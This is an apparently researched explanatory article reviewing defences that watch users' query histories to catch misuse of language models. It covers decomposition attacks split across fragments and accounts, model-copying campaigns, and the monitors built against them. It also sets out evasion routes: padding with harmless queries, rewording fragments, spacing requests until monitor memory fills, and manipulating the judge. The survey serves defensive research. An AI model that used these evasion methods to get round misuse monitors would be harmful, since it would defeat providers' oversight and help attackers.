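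## Can one user's history reveal language model misuse?

A user's history can reveal misuse that no single request shows. But the monitors researchers have tested so far miss many attacks, flag many innocent users or intervene at the wrong time. Most also work only if the operator can trace each request to the user who sent it. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) and *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* examine the separate problem of attackers who split a task across several accounts.

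### What changes from images to text

Image defenses look for similar queries, but the parts of a text task may have almost no words in common even when they serve the same purpose. For example, someone planning a surprise party might ask separately for a restaurant and a cake recipe.

Comparing meanings instead of words doesn't solve this. An embedding is a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings, much like the codes that image defenses store. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TwinGate* that even the embeddings of one attack's steps can have almost no similarity. A similarity threshold loose enough to link the cake recipe to the restaurant would link both to nearly everything else. Similar queries can also be unrelated, as when two strangers with no common plan ask for almost the same recipe.

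Researchers therefore mostly have another language model read the requests, judge their combined purpose and return a score or a verdict.

### Building a test for split-up tasks

Brown and colleagues built a benchmark for this problem, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. They assume that the attacker has a weak open model without safeguards and can also send requests to a strong model that refuses harmful ones. The attacker gains something only if the strong model's answers to the fragments help the weak model finish a task that it couldn't do alone. The researchers call this gain misuse uplift:

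Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the share of the tasks T that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes alone.

Existing questions weren't suitable. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice collection on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, so an attacker would have had no reason to split them up. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more harmful and more difficult, then applied three filters:

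1. Several strong models that rarely refuse had to agree on the answer. This agreement stood in for checking by experts.
2. A safety-trained Claude model had to refuse the question.
3. Weaker open models had to get it wrong in at least four of five runs.

The filters reduced the pool to 4,042 questions, then 1,227, and finally 50 biology questions. The paper's main text gives the starting pool as 4,800, but the three rounds in its appendix add up to 7,500. Either way, about 1% or less of the pool survived. The pipeline also produced 15 cybersecurity questions, on which attackers gained less, partly because models refused fewer of them in the first place.

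GPT-5 got only 1% of the biology questions right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. Splitting the questions raised the score to 45%, and an improved splitting method raised it to 51%. The weak model alone scored about 25%, the same as guessing among four options, so the uplift was roughly 25 points.

The uplift depends on how much stronger the guarded model is than the open ones. When Brown and colleagues replaced the weak model with four much stronger open models, using GPT-5 added between 0 and 37 points. The larger gains were partly due to open models refusing some of the questions.

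### Judging one request at a time

The researchers then tested whether a detector could tell fragments of the refused questions from fragments of ordinary WMDP questions. Both cover similar subjects, so topic alone does little to distinguish them.

They measured this with AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful requests caught against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three harmful requests score 9, 6 and 4, and three harmless ones score 7, 3 and 2. The harmful request scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

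Llama Guard 3 8B, a small open model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on fragments. A jailbreak disguises the harmful goal but still contains it, whereas a fragment leaves it out. In a Llama model's internal representations, the jailbreaks were close to the refused questions and most fragments were close to the harmless ones. Splitting a task into more pieces made the fragments look even more ordinary.

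Training Llama Guard on a fifth of the prompts raised its AUC to 0.89 for jailbreaks and 0.76 for fragments. These figures are optimistic, because a real defender would rarely have training prompts made by the same attacker in the same way.

### From a rolling window to a suspicion buffer

The simplest way to judge a user is to show a language model that user's latest requests. Brown and colleagues assumed that the model could read about 30 requests at once. This rolling window worked well when half of an attacker's requests were harmful, because about 15 of the 30 would then be harmful fragments.

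The window fails when the attacker mixes in harmless requests, because these push the fragments out. If one request in 100 is harmful, the window has only about a 4% chance at any given time of containing two or more fragments for the model to connect.

Brown and colleagues therefore proposed a buffer that keeps the most suspicious requests instead of the latest ones:

1. The trained Llama Guard scores each request for harmfulness.
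2. The system keeps the 30 requests with the highest scores from the user's whole history.
3. A language model reads these 30, from most to least suspicious, and labels the user harmful or harmless.
4. If the label is "harmful", the service refuses the user's later requests.

A fragment from months ago stays in the buffer until enough higher-scoring requests displace it. The check takes one extra model call, and because the buffer changes less often than a rolling window, the operator can reuse more of the computation.

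The buffer depends on fragments looking at least slightly suspicious by themselves. If a user has sent 396 harmless requests and four fragments, an AUC of 0.76 means that about 95 of the harmless requests would outscore a fragment on average, so many fragments would never get into a buffer of 30. This calculation assumes that the harmless requests are on similar subjects to the attack, as they are in the benchmark. Requests on unrelated subjects would presumably score much lower.

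In tests on simulated users with 10 to 400 requests each, the trained Llama Guard had an AUC of 0.79 with the buffer, up from 0.76 on single requests. Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, improved from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model is probably better at finding a pattern in a list of requests. But the two sets of AUCs aren't strictly comparable, because the single-request AUCs measure how well a model ranks requests and the buffer AUCs measure how well it ranks users, and a user's 30 requests contain more evidence than one.

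### Most of the flags were false

At a threshold that caught 90% of harmful cases, only 13% to 19% of the buffer's flags were correct. Judging each request alone was much worse when harmful requests were rare. With that method, 16% of flags were correct when one in ten of an attacker's requests was harmful, but almost none were correct when one in 4,000 was.

The remaining 81% to 87% of the buffer's flags were wrong. The paper lists these figures under "FPR", although that abbreviation usually means false positive rate, the share of innocent users who are flagged.

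The buffer's results barely changed as harmful requests became rarer, which is a reason to doubt them. If one request in 4,000 is harmful, even an attacker with 400 requests has only about a 10% chance of having sent one. No detector could recognize 90% of such attackers from their requests, unless the simulation gave each attacker at least one fragment. At the lowest rates, the buffer may have flagged nearly everyone, in which case the share of correct flags would be roughly the share of attackers among the simulated users.

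Attackers are probably much rarer on a real service, so even if the detector flagged only 1% of innocent users, most of the users it flagged would be innocent.

### Reading a conversation as it grows

Other monitors follow one conversation and reassess it after each new request. In the sequential monitor that Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed in 2025, a language model reads all the user's requests so far and judges whether together they serve a harmful aim.

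*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* tested this approach on 582 harmful and 583 harmless conversations between a user and an AI agent, a model that can act through tools such as email. The users' requests came from data published by Yueh-Han and colleagues. A version that read every message in the conversation reached an AUC of 0.96 and caught 96% of the attacks at a false positive rate of at most 10%.

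A monitor given only the agent's current message already had an AUC of 0.90, so memory contributed less to this result than one might expect. That AUC is well above the 0.60 for fragments in the study by Brown and colleagues, probably because an agent's actions reveal more about the goal than a harmless-looking question does.

The benchmark also measures whether a monitor raises its first flag within a harm window, which runs from the agent's first harmful step to the action that completes the task. The sequential monitor did so in only 17% of the harmful conversations. Most of its other flags came too early, many of them on the user message just before the agent's first harmful step. A version that rated only the agent's actions reached 43%, and the best monitor in the study reached about 50%. These timing results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the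 same conversations they used for scoring.

An early flag isn't necessarily a mistake if the operator only wants to know which users to watch. An early flag matters more if it automatically ends the conversation, because an innocent user might have taken the same preparatory steps. Many of the 21 early flags the researchers read were on such steps, and one came before anything harmful had appeared.

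The benchmark includes copies of the harmful conversations in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors that rated the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. These flags count as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. But a refused request is evidence about the user, so an operator could reasonably keep it on record without blocking anything.

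The sequential monitor did no better than chance (an AUC of 0.52) when the harmful instruction came from an email or web page that the agent had read. In that case the user has done nothing wrong, so a record of the user's requests would be little help. The benchmark is also limited more broadly because a single model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results, and the attacks don't adapt to the monitor.

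### Checking the answer before delivery

The sequential monitor did much worse in a harder test. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) object in *One Turn Too Late* that a monitor given only the user's requests can't track how much the model has revealed. Whether a set of questions is dangerous can depend on how detailed the answers are.

Their own monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation together with the model's next answer before the user sees it, then delivers or blocks that answer. The aim is to block at the closure turn, the earliest point at which the user would have enough information to cause harm:

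t* = min{t : Suff(xₜ, g) = 1}

Here xₜ is the conversation up to turn t, including the undelivered answer, and g is the harmful goal. Suff equals 1 if the information in xₜ would be enough for a capable person to achieve g. A harmless conversation has no closure turn.

*THRD* (2026) instead evaluates each answer after delivering it and uses the result at the next turn. The paper argues that a single partly helpful answer rarely completes a harmful task. This is true of most turns, but the answer at the closure turn does complete the task, and the system would deliver it unless earlier turns had already raised an alarm.

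To train and test TurnGate, Shen and colleagues used an automated attacker to generate 8,000 harmful conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. They added 8,000 harmless ones that use similar technical terms. Each set comes from 400 starting requests, with 20 conversations per request. The researchers kept 15% of the starting requests for testing, so the results for attacks are based on about 60 different goals.

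| Monitor | Sees answers | Harmless conversations blocked | Attacks blocked at the closure turn | Attacks blocked too early | Attacks blocked too late or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, Qwen3-4B | No | 10% | 8% | 9% | 83% |
| Sequential, GPT-5.2 | No | 35% | 29% | 30% | 41% |
| Untrained monitor, GPT-5.2 | Yes | 17% | 14% | 7% | 79% |
| TurnGate, first training stage only | Yes | 16% | 34% | 28% | 38% |
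| TurnGate | Yes | 17% | 41% | 41% | 18% |

Shen and colleagues also calculate a score that gives partial credit for early blocks. A block at the closure turn t* earns 1 point, and an earlier block at turn η earns η/t*. For example, blocking at turn 3 when the closure turn is 6 earns half a point. TurnGate averaged 0.60 on the attacks, compared with 0.43 for the sequential monitor on GPT-5.2.

TurnGate is clearly the best monitor in this comparison, even though it runs on a model with only four billion parameters. But the table doesn't show that seeing the answers explains its lead. The untrained monitor also saw them and missed 79% of attacks, although it blocked fewer harmless conversations than the sequential monitor on the same model. TurnGate's advantage seems to come largely from its training, first on examples with a correct decision for each turn and then with rewards for good timing.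 Separating the effect of training from the effect of seeing the answers would require a trained monitor that sees only the requests, and the main comparison doesn't include one.

TurnGate also performed poorly against an attacker who could back up and try another route after a block. This attacker achieved 26% of the harmful goals within one round of five attempts and just under 68% within five rounds. If each round had an independent 26% chance of success, the figure after five rounds would be 78%. Persistence therefore helps much as it does against a randomized model, though some harder goals were still not achieved.

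TurnGate makes its decisions within a single conversation. An operator who also recorded each user's blocked answers could suspend the account after the first few, which would probably stop many of these attacks. The experiment doesn't include such a record.

The monitor also performed worse on unfamiliar subjects. After training only on chemistry, TurnGate missed 50% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 21% after training on cybersecurity. After training only on cybersecurity, it missed 41% of chemistry attacks instead of 12%, and blocked 26% of harmless conversations instead of 3%. Misses more than doubled in both cases, though Shen and colleagues call the decline moderate. The decline matters because an operator can't train on every kind of misuse in advance.

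### Separating the record from the judgment

Long histories cause problems even when they fit entirely in the window. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, found that monitors reading a long record tend to treat everything as suspicious. They propose using two model calls instead. The first reads the full record and writes a neutral list of relevant facts, called a ledger. The second receives only the ledger and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

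They tested this on records of an AI agent that reads a user's emails and pays the user's debts. They padded the records with irrelevant steps, to more than 50,000 tokens in the longest group, and planted violations such as a payment to a lookalike address or a forbidden transfer split into smaller ones. Each record had a matching version without the violation.

The main measure was the suspicion gap, the average score for records with a violation minus the average for matched harmless records. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the longest records, the gap was close to zero when the monitor read everything at once, but above 1.5 for most kinds of violation when it used the ledger.

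The split transfers are the closest match to a decomposition attack, and the ledger had mixed results on them. When asked to judge the full record, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in 80% to 100% of cases, apparently because the task looked like a request for help with money laundering. The ledger's neutral wording avoided these refusals, but it sometimes removed the signs that made the payments suspicious, so the second call gave them low scores.

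The comparison probably also favors the ledger, because Yang and colleagues wrote separate instructions for extracting the facts relevant to each of the four kinds of violation, while the ordinary monitor had only general instructions. An operator watching a user's requests wouldn't know which harmful goal to look for. The experiment also covers an agent's actions rather than a user's requests, so it is only indirect evidence about user histories.

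Other designs keep even less of the text. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tracks a few running measures, including how far the conversation has drifted and whether the model's refusals are softening. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces each exchange to 15 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the user has set a harmful objective and whether the answer gives procedural detail. It then applies ten fixed rules to detect forbidden combinations of facts within one exchange or across two neighboring ones. For example, a rule of the form F(p ∧ X q) matches if fact p is true in some exchange and fact q is true in the next. Some facts describe the earlier conversation, such as whether an old objective is still active, so these short rules can take account of a longer history.

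Each flag comes with the rule, facts and turns that triggered it, so a human reviewer can check it more easily than a bare score. The verdict still depends on extracting the facts correctly from ordinary language. Every rule also requires the model to have given substantive help, so a user would never trigger a flag if the model refused all their harmful requests.

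## Can requests be linked across accounts by their content?

A service can link requests from different accounts by their content when an attacker reuses wording or keeps returning to one kind of task. In simulated traffic, this caught more attacks than judging each conversation separately, but missed many and flagged between 1.5% and 4.3% of honest conversations. It also caught people who tried variants of one jailbreak from several accounts, which is much like what someone attacking a randomized model would do to avoid account bans.

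### Clusters instead of accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* describes a monitor for cyberattacks split across many accounts. Standard monitors read one conversation at a time, and one of them caught these split attacks only a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks by AI agents.

The new monitor takes the idea of a buffer of suspicious requests, which Brown and colleagues had proposed for single users, and applies it to groups of similar requests from anyone:

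1. A model scores each request for signs of misuse.
2. An embedding model computes the request's embedding.
3. The monitor compares this embedding with the center of each existing cluster and assigns the request to the nearest.
4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries, along with their scores and the sessions they came from.
5. If the request or its cluster has accumulated enough suspicious evidence, a language model reads the cluster's top entries and decides whether to allow the request.

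The researchers tell this judge to treat related offensive steps across several sessions as the strongest evidence and to give less weight to repetition within one session. Mentioning a software vulnerability isn't enough for a denial, but a single concrete attack step can be if the surrounding activity is already suspicious. The researchers warn that this policy may block legitimate defensive security work.

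The method needs fragments that resemble each other at least slightly. The parts of a cyberattack often share a target, file names or tools. Requests as different as the party planner's would probably fall into separate clusters.

### Why clusters cost less

If a million stored requests form 2,000 clusters, the monitor can assign a new request to a cluster with 2,000 comparisons instead of a million. It also avoids regrouping the clusters each time, which would require comparing about two million pairs of cluster centers. The researchers' estimates of computation and the measured storage both grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

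The judge is the slow part, but few requests reach it. The researchers report negligible extra delay for about 99% of user traffic.

Keeping only the top entries may also help the judge. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a judge that read every message in order with one that read a buffer of the 50 most suspicious fragments. When the attacks were visible only across sessions, the full-log judge's detection rate fell by about half, even though the log fit easily into the model's context window. The buffer judge did better on both sets of scenarios. This evidence is preliminary, because each set had only 54 scenarios and all the judges came from one family of models.

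Azarafrooz also points out that the order of the buffer's entries affects how much computation each check takes. A language model can reuse its earlier work for the unchanged opening of a text, so a buffer that keeps reshuffling its entries adds to the work of each check.

### How much the monitor caught

The researchers simulated data center traffic with either 10 or 100 times as many benign conversations as attack conversations. They counted how many campaigns (complete attacks, including all their conversations) each monitor caught:

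| Benign traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Clustering | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 times | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 times | Clustering | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 times | Clustering, more sensitive setting | 85% | 4.3% |
| 100 times | Standard, more sensitive setting | 85% | 9.0% |

Clustering halves the false positives at the same detection rate, but a service with a million benign conversations a day would still get about 15,000 false flags at the strictest of these settings. That is probably too many for automatic bans, though it might be acceptable if the service only refused one request per flag.

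A real service would also have far more than 100 benign conversations for each harmful one. The researchers say the monitor's advantage narrows as benign traffic grows very large, presumably because each cluster contains conversations from more unrelated people.

The monitor also caught attacks earlier. At 100 times the benign traffic, the monitor with clustering caught 85% of campaigns, and its delay before detection was 25.4 harmful steps by one measure. A standard monitor caught 68%, with a delay of 37.2 steps. The measure counts a missed campaign as if it were detected at its end, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns.

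### Two months of red-teaming

Six red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, then spent two months testing successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments and reset the monitor's memory, which gave them much more help than an outside attacker would have.

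The researchers found two weaknesses in the monitor. Changes in vocabulary or file names could scatter one attack across several neighboring clusters, which delayed the judge's review, so the researchers made the monitor consider related clusters together. Ambiguous entries also stayed in memory too long and caused false positives, so the monitor now removes duplicates and shows the judge only the most suspicious entries.

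The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which the red-teamers split a task within one conversation. It also caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which they tried to manipulate the judge. The researchers acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

The red-teaming also showed, unexpectedly, that the monitor flagged harmful requests more often when it had seen more related activity in other sessions, even when the attacker used an ordinary jailbreak and hadn't divided the task. The red-teamers had reused variants of their jailbreaks across sessions and user IDs, so the judge saw several versions together. As the history within a single conversation grew longer, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then stopped rising.

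This is the closest available evidence on repeated queries to a language model from several accounts. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per try, making five tries on each of twenty accounts, had about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the service recognized the requests as related and blocked them after ten tries in total, that chance would be just under 10%, however many accounts the attacker opened.

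However, this result is only a correlation. Sessions with a lot of related activity may have differed in other ways. For example, the red-teamers may have become more explicit by then. Six people working on the same set of tasks may also reuse text more than unconnected attackers would. Since the monitor removes duplicates before the judge reads a cluster, a hundred identical requests might leave less evidence than a hundred variants, but an operator could catch identical requests with an exact lookup.

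Some independent evidence suggests that attackers reuse text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) examined about 15,300 prompt injections, which are instructions people plant in web pages to hijack the AI systems that read them. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. Another 144 templates appeared only once, so a monitor that relies on reuse would have nothing to match them with. The study covers web pages, not accounts on one service, so it supports the general claim that attackers reuse text more than the specific finding about jailbreaks.

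Matching gets harder as the number of stored campaigns grows. *HoneyRoute* (2026) tested whether a system could trace a disguised request to the attack campaign it came from. The system's first match was right 35% of the time with 60 stored campaigns and 25% with 150. Both rates are far better than chance, but a large service might need to store many more than 150 campaigns.

### TwinGate

TwinGate, by Sun and colleagues, tries to link fragments that don't resemble each other. It uses no account information and compares each request with the stored requests of every user.

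The system has two encoders. One is an ordinary text encoder, which gives similar codes to requests with similar surface meaning. The researchers trained the other to give similar codes to fragments of the same harmful task, even if the fragments have no subject in common. For the code zᵢ of a harmful fragment, training minimizes

Lᵢ = −(1/|P|) Σ log[exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ)],

where P is the set of other texts from the same harmful task, the outer sum runs over the members p of P, and j runs over all the other texts in the training batch. The dot product measures similarity, and τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to it. With τ = 0.2, one related text at a similarity of 0.8 and one unrelated text at 0.2, the loss is about 0.05. If the two similarities are swapped, it rises to about 3.05.

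Harmless requests appear only as unrelated texts in this formula. Training pushes them away from the harmful ones but never pulls them together, because tight clusters of harmless requests could end up close to harmful ones. Each group also included the complete harmful request, which helps connect dissimilar fragments that are both related to the whole task. Detection was much worse without the complete request.

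When a request arrives, TwinGate makes up to two checks:

1. If the ordinary encoder finds a stored request with nearly the same meaning, TwinGate repeats the decision it made on that one.
2. Otherwise, it blocks the request if the trained encoder finds a close match among the stored requests, and allows it if not.

The first check keeps popular harmless questions from triggering the second. But it also makes TwinGate allow every exact repeat of a request it has already allowed. TwinGate would therefore not stop someone who resends an allowed request to a randomized model, hoping for a different answer.

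As with other query histories, the first fragment of an attack normally passes. In one test, TwinGate blocked at least one fragment in 77% of attacks while flagging less than 0.2% of harmless requests. The first block came at fragment 2.65 on average, so the attacker usually had one or two answers by then. Requiring three matches before blocking would have lowered the detection rate to 51%.

TwinGate handles more than 1,700 requests a second on four graphics processors, but its memory fills quickly. One 40 GB processor can hold about six million stored codes of one type, which is less than an hour of traffic at full speed. The system can merge similar old requests to save space. In a test with fragments spaced as far apart as possible, detection remained good when the store was a quarter the size of the total traffic, but became much worse at a tenth. An attacker who waits long enough between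 requests may therefore escape detection.

Sun and colleagues also tested TwinGate against adaptive attacks. The attack success rate was about 99% without a defense and 9% with TwinGate. It rose to 16% when the attacker reworded every fragment, and to 18% when the attacker had a full copy of the trained encoder. Extra attempts barely helped, perhaps because TwinGate also stores failed attempts and can match later requests against them.

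The researchers also derive a limit on how many fragments can escape detection. Fragments that don't match must be at least some distance r apart, and all of them must be within a distance R of the harmful task. In d dimensions, they argue, at most (2R/r)^d will fit. This limit has little bearing on real attacks, which need only a few fragments. With R = r and d = 10, for example, it allows 1,024. The limit is also slightly too low because it ignores the space at the edges. On a line with R = r/2, two fragments fit, one at each end, but the formula allows only one.

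The good results may depend on the test attacks resembling the training attacks. The same attack framework produced the harmful fragments for both, although detection fell only slightly on fragments from a language model left out of training. In a stricter later study by Sun and colleagues, neither TwinGate nor a version of the clustering monitor with a much smaller judge stopped any attacks.

### Testing traffic as a whole

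An operator can also check whether overall traffic has changed, without linking particular requests. A two-sample test does this by comparing the latest batch of prompts with ordinary traffic known to contain no attacks, to assess whether both come from the same distribution.

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (ICML 2026) applies a two-sample test to a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. The test needs no examples of attacks, so it could in principle detect new kinds. It also identifies which features of the hidden states differ, which a reviewer can use as a starting point. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

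The main difficulty is that harmless prompts dilute the attack. Suppose a simple test compares the average score of prompts on some feature, and attack prompts score three standard deviations higher than ordinary ones. If attack prompts make up a share s of a batch of n prompts, they raise the batch average by 3s standard deviations, while chance moves it by about 1/√n. The rise is at least three times the chance variation only if n is at least 1/s². That means 10,000 prompts if 1% are attacks, and a million if 0.1% are. A more adaptive test may need fewer, but a rare attack will still be hard to detect in a large batch.

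Attackers can also make detection harder by mixing ordinary text into their queries. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), this cut one monitor's detection rate for accounts that were copying a model from 85% to 21–24%.

Harmless changes in traffic can also set off a two-sample test. A school holiday or a major news story changes what people ask about, and the reference traffic soon becomes outdated. Replacing it with recent traffic risks including attacks in the reference. Even a correct alarm applies to a whole batch, so the operator still has to find the accounts responsible, and by then the model may have answered their requests.

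### Learning from earlier jailbreaks

A service can also use its query history to retrain a detector that then judges each request alone. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JailbreaksOverTime* on 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 ordinary ones, dated from February to December 2023. They looked only at universal jailbreaks, reusable texts that work with many different harmful requests.

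A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers also retrained it every week on all the prompts so far, using its own predictions as labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks over the whole period from 4.2% to 0.3%, matching the result of retraining with correct labels. Self-training worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to keep recognizing most new ones. With only one week of correct labels at the start, the self-trained detector couldn't reach a 0.1% false positive rate.

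The data make the task easier than it would be on a live service. The researchers generated about 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts from 76 jailbreaks on a public website, rather than collecting them from real use. They chose ten prompts a day according to how popular each jailbreak was or how quickly it was gaining votes. Each of the 76 appears about 40 times on average, combined with different harmful requests. A jailbreak enters the data only on the day its votes peaked, which leaves out the period when few people knew about it. The researchers assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector.

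Piet and colleagues propose a second method, for new kinds of jailbreak, in which the defender sends the repeated queries. If a prompt has produced a harmful answer, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. It flags the jailbreak if the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm. This helps distinguish a reusable jailbreak from a prompt that worked once by chance, although a weakly protected model may answer many of the test requests regardless of the jailbreak.

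The second method caught 96% of jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, at a 1% false positive rate. It was less accurate than the retrained detector on familiar attacks but much better on two kinds of automated attack missing from the data. Among prompts of these two kinds that produced harmful answers, it caught 79% and 51%, while the retrained detector caught 14% and 10%. But it can act only after the model has given a harmful answer, and it misses jailbreaks written for a single request.

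Both methods can detect a known jailbreak sent from a new account, which a per-account history can't do. Neither shows whether two accounts belong to the same attacker or detects harmful tasks split into ordinary-looking fragments.

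## Can query monitoring catch campaigns to copy a model?

A company can copy some of a language model's abilities by collecting the model's answers and training another model on them. US developers say several Chinese companies have done this through thousands of accounts. In tests on real chat traffic, a monitor that saw only the queries caught most simple copying campaigns. However, the attacker in those tests controlled at least a tenth of the accounts, a far larger share than an attacker would have on a big service.

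### How copying works

Model extraction means querying a model to reproduce it, or some of its abilities, in another model. With language models it usually involves distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Developers often distill their own large models into cheaper ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers unauthorized distillation, in which an outsider collects the teacher's answers through ordinary access to a service.

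Suppose a company wants its model to get better at school math. It sends thousands of problems to a stronger model and trains on the worked solutions. Each request is harmless, and answering it violates none of the stronger model's rules, so a jailbreak detector would find nothing. But the company needs far more answers than an attacker who combines a few fragments, so the provider has more evidence.

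### Checking one client at a time

Early detectors examined each client's queries separately. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes one for catching attackers who copy an image classifier. These attackers often have few natural pictures, so they make artificial ones by changing earlier pictures by a fixed amount. The distances between their queries cluster around a few values, whereas the distances between an honest client's pictures roughly follow a bell curve.

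For each new picture, PRADA finds the distance to the nearest stored picture from the same client that received the same label. Once it has more than 100 distances, it uses the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W, which lies between 0 and 1, to measure how well they fit a bell curve. It raises an alarm if W is below a threshold.

On handwritten digits, PRADA caught two attacks within 140 queries, soon after they switched to artificial pictures, and raised no false alarms. On traffic signs, a threshold strict enough to catch all four attacks also caused many false alarms on sequences of photographs that imitated a car approaching a sign.

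An attacker with one account could add dummy queries to restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take at least three to ten times as many dummy queries as attack queries. They also acknowledged that an attacker could use more accounts. Sixteen accounts sending 100 queries each could complete a 1,600-query attack before PRADA had enough distances to test any account.

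PRADA also works badly on text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) applied its original procedure to language model queries in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*. PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, no better than chance.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google recognized the attack in real time.

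Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its model Claude. It said they had collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers. None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee, according to Just Security.

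Anthropic says the volume and repetitive structure of the prompts stood out. But it traced the campaigns to particular labs through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. So this case doesn't show that a provider could have linked the accounts by their queries alone.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese labs and attributes the largest, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, to Alibaba. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly three million requests a day, or about 850 each. Each request contained the same added instruction to write out Claude's reasoning. A provider could look for such heavy, repetitive use with simple volume checks and text matching. Stopping it is harder, because when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic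 quickly moved to another.

Moonshot's later campaign would be much harder to recognize from the queries. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded requests to Claude from real customers who thought they were using Moonshot's model, showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or only five or six per account per day.

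Attackers also divide their work between providers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI describe campaigns that switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Each provider may see only part of a campaign, so the agencies advise model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their records.

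### Comparing batches of traffic

Liu and colleagues used a two-sample test to look for copying in batches of 1,500 queries, from any number of accounts. It compares their embeddings with those of past honest traffic (the reference), using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average similarity within the batch + average similarity within the reference − 2 × average similarity between the two.

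If all three averages are 0.5, the result is zero and nothing looks unusual. If the average similarity between the two sets drops to 0.4 while the other two averages stay at 0.5, the result is 0.2.

The test flagged 0.3% of honest batches and every batch that came entirely from an attacker. It caught 94% of batches in which one query in ten came from an attacker, but only 59% when the share was one in twenty. In one experiment, attackers who chose queries closer to honest traffic lowered detection at the one-in-twenty level from 84% to 70%, but the copied model's accuracy also fell from 76% to 67%.

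Most of the honest queries came from fixed research datasets, so they didn't drift over time as real traffic does. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the same kind of test gave false alarms 11.6% of the time on real chats, against a target of 1%.

### Looking for accounts that move together

Khilar asked what a provider can learn from queries if network and payment data don't link the accounts. The study used WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and treated each internet address as an account. Khilar replaced 50 ordinary accounts with colluding ones, which together sent about 1,640 prompts a week. Each colluder sent as many prompts as a typical user, so none stood out by volume. In the main tests, the colluders' prompts were generated math problems.

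The monitor works in five steps:

1. It summarizes the topics of each account's queries as a list of numbers.
2. It subtracts what people usually asked about in the previous four weeks, which leaves the account's deviation from normal.
3. It looks for a group of accounts that deviate in the same direction.
4. It gives the group a high score if the queries share a broad topic but include few near-duplicates, which are common in groups of ordinary users.
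5. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold based on whole past weeks.

Attackers can try to defeat the third step by padding each account with ordinary prompts. Suppose 50 colluders each deviate by 2 units toward math, and one student deviates by 9 units toward chemistry. The original monitor in effect adds up squared deviations, so it picks the colluders, whose total is 50 × 2² = 200, over the student, whose total is 9² = 81. If half of the colluders' prompts are ordinary, their deviations shrink to 1 and their total to 50, so the monitor picks the student instead.

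Khilar's improved version, called hollowed selection, ignores the size of each deviation and compares only directions. It also leaves out each account's similarity to itself. The student scores zero because nobody else deviates toward chemistry. Each colluder scores 49, with or without padding, because it matches 49 others. Real accounts are noisier than this, so padding still weakens the signal.

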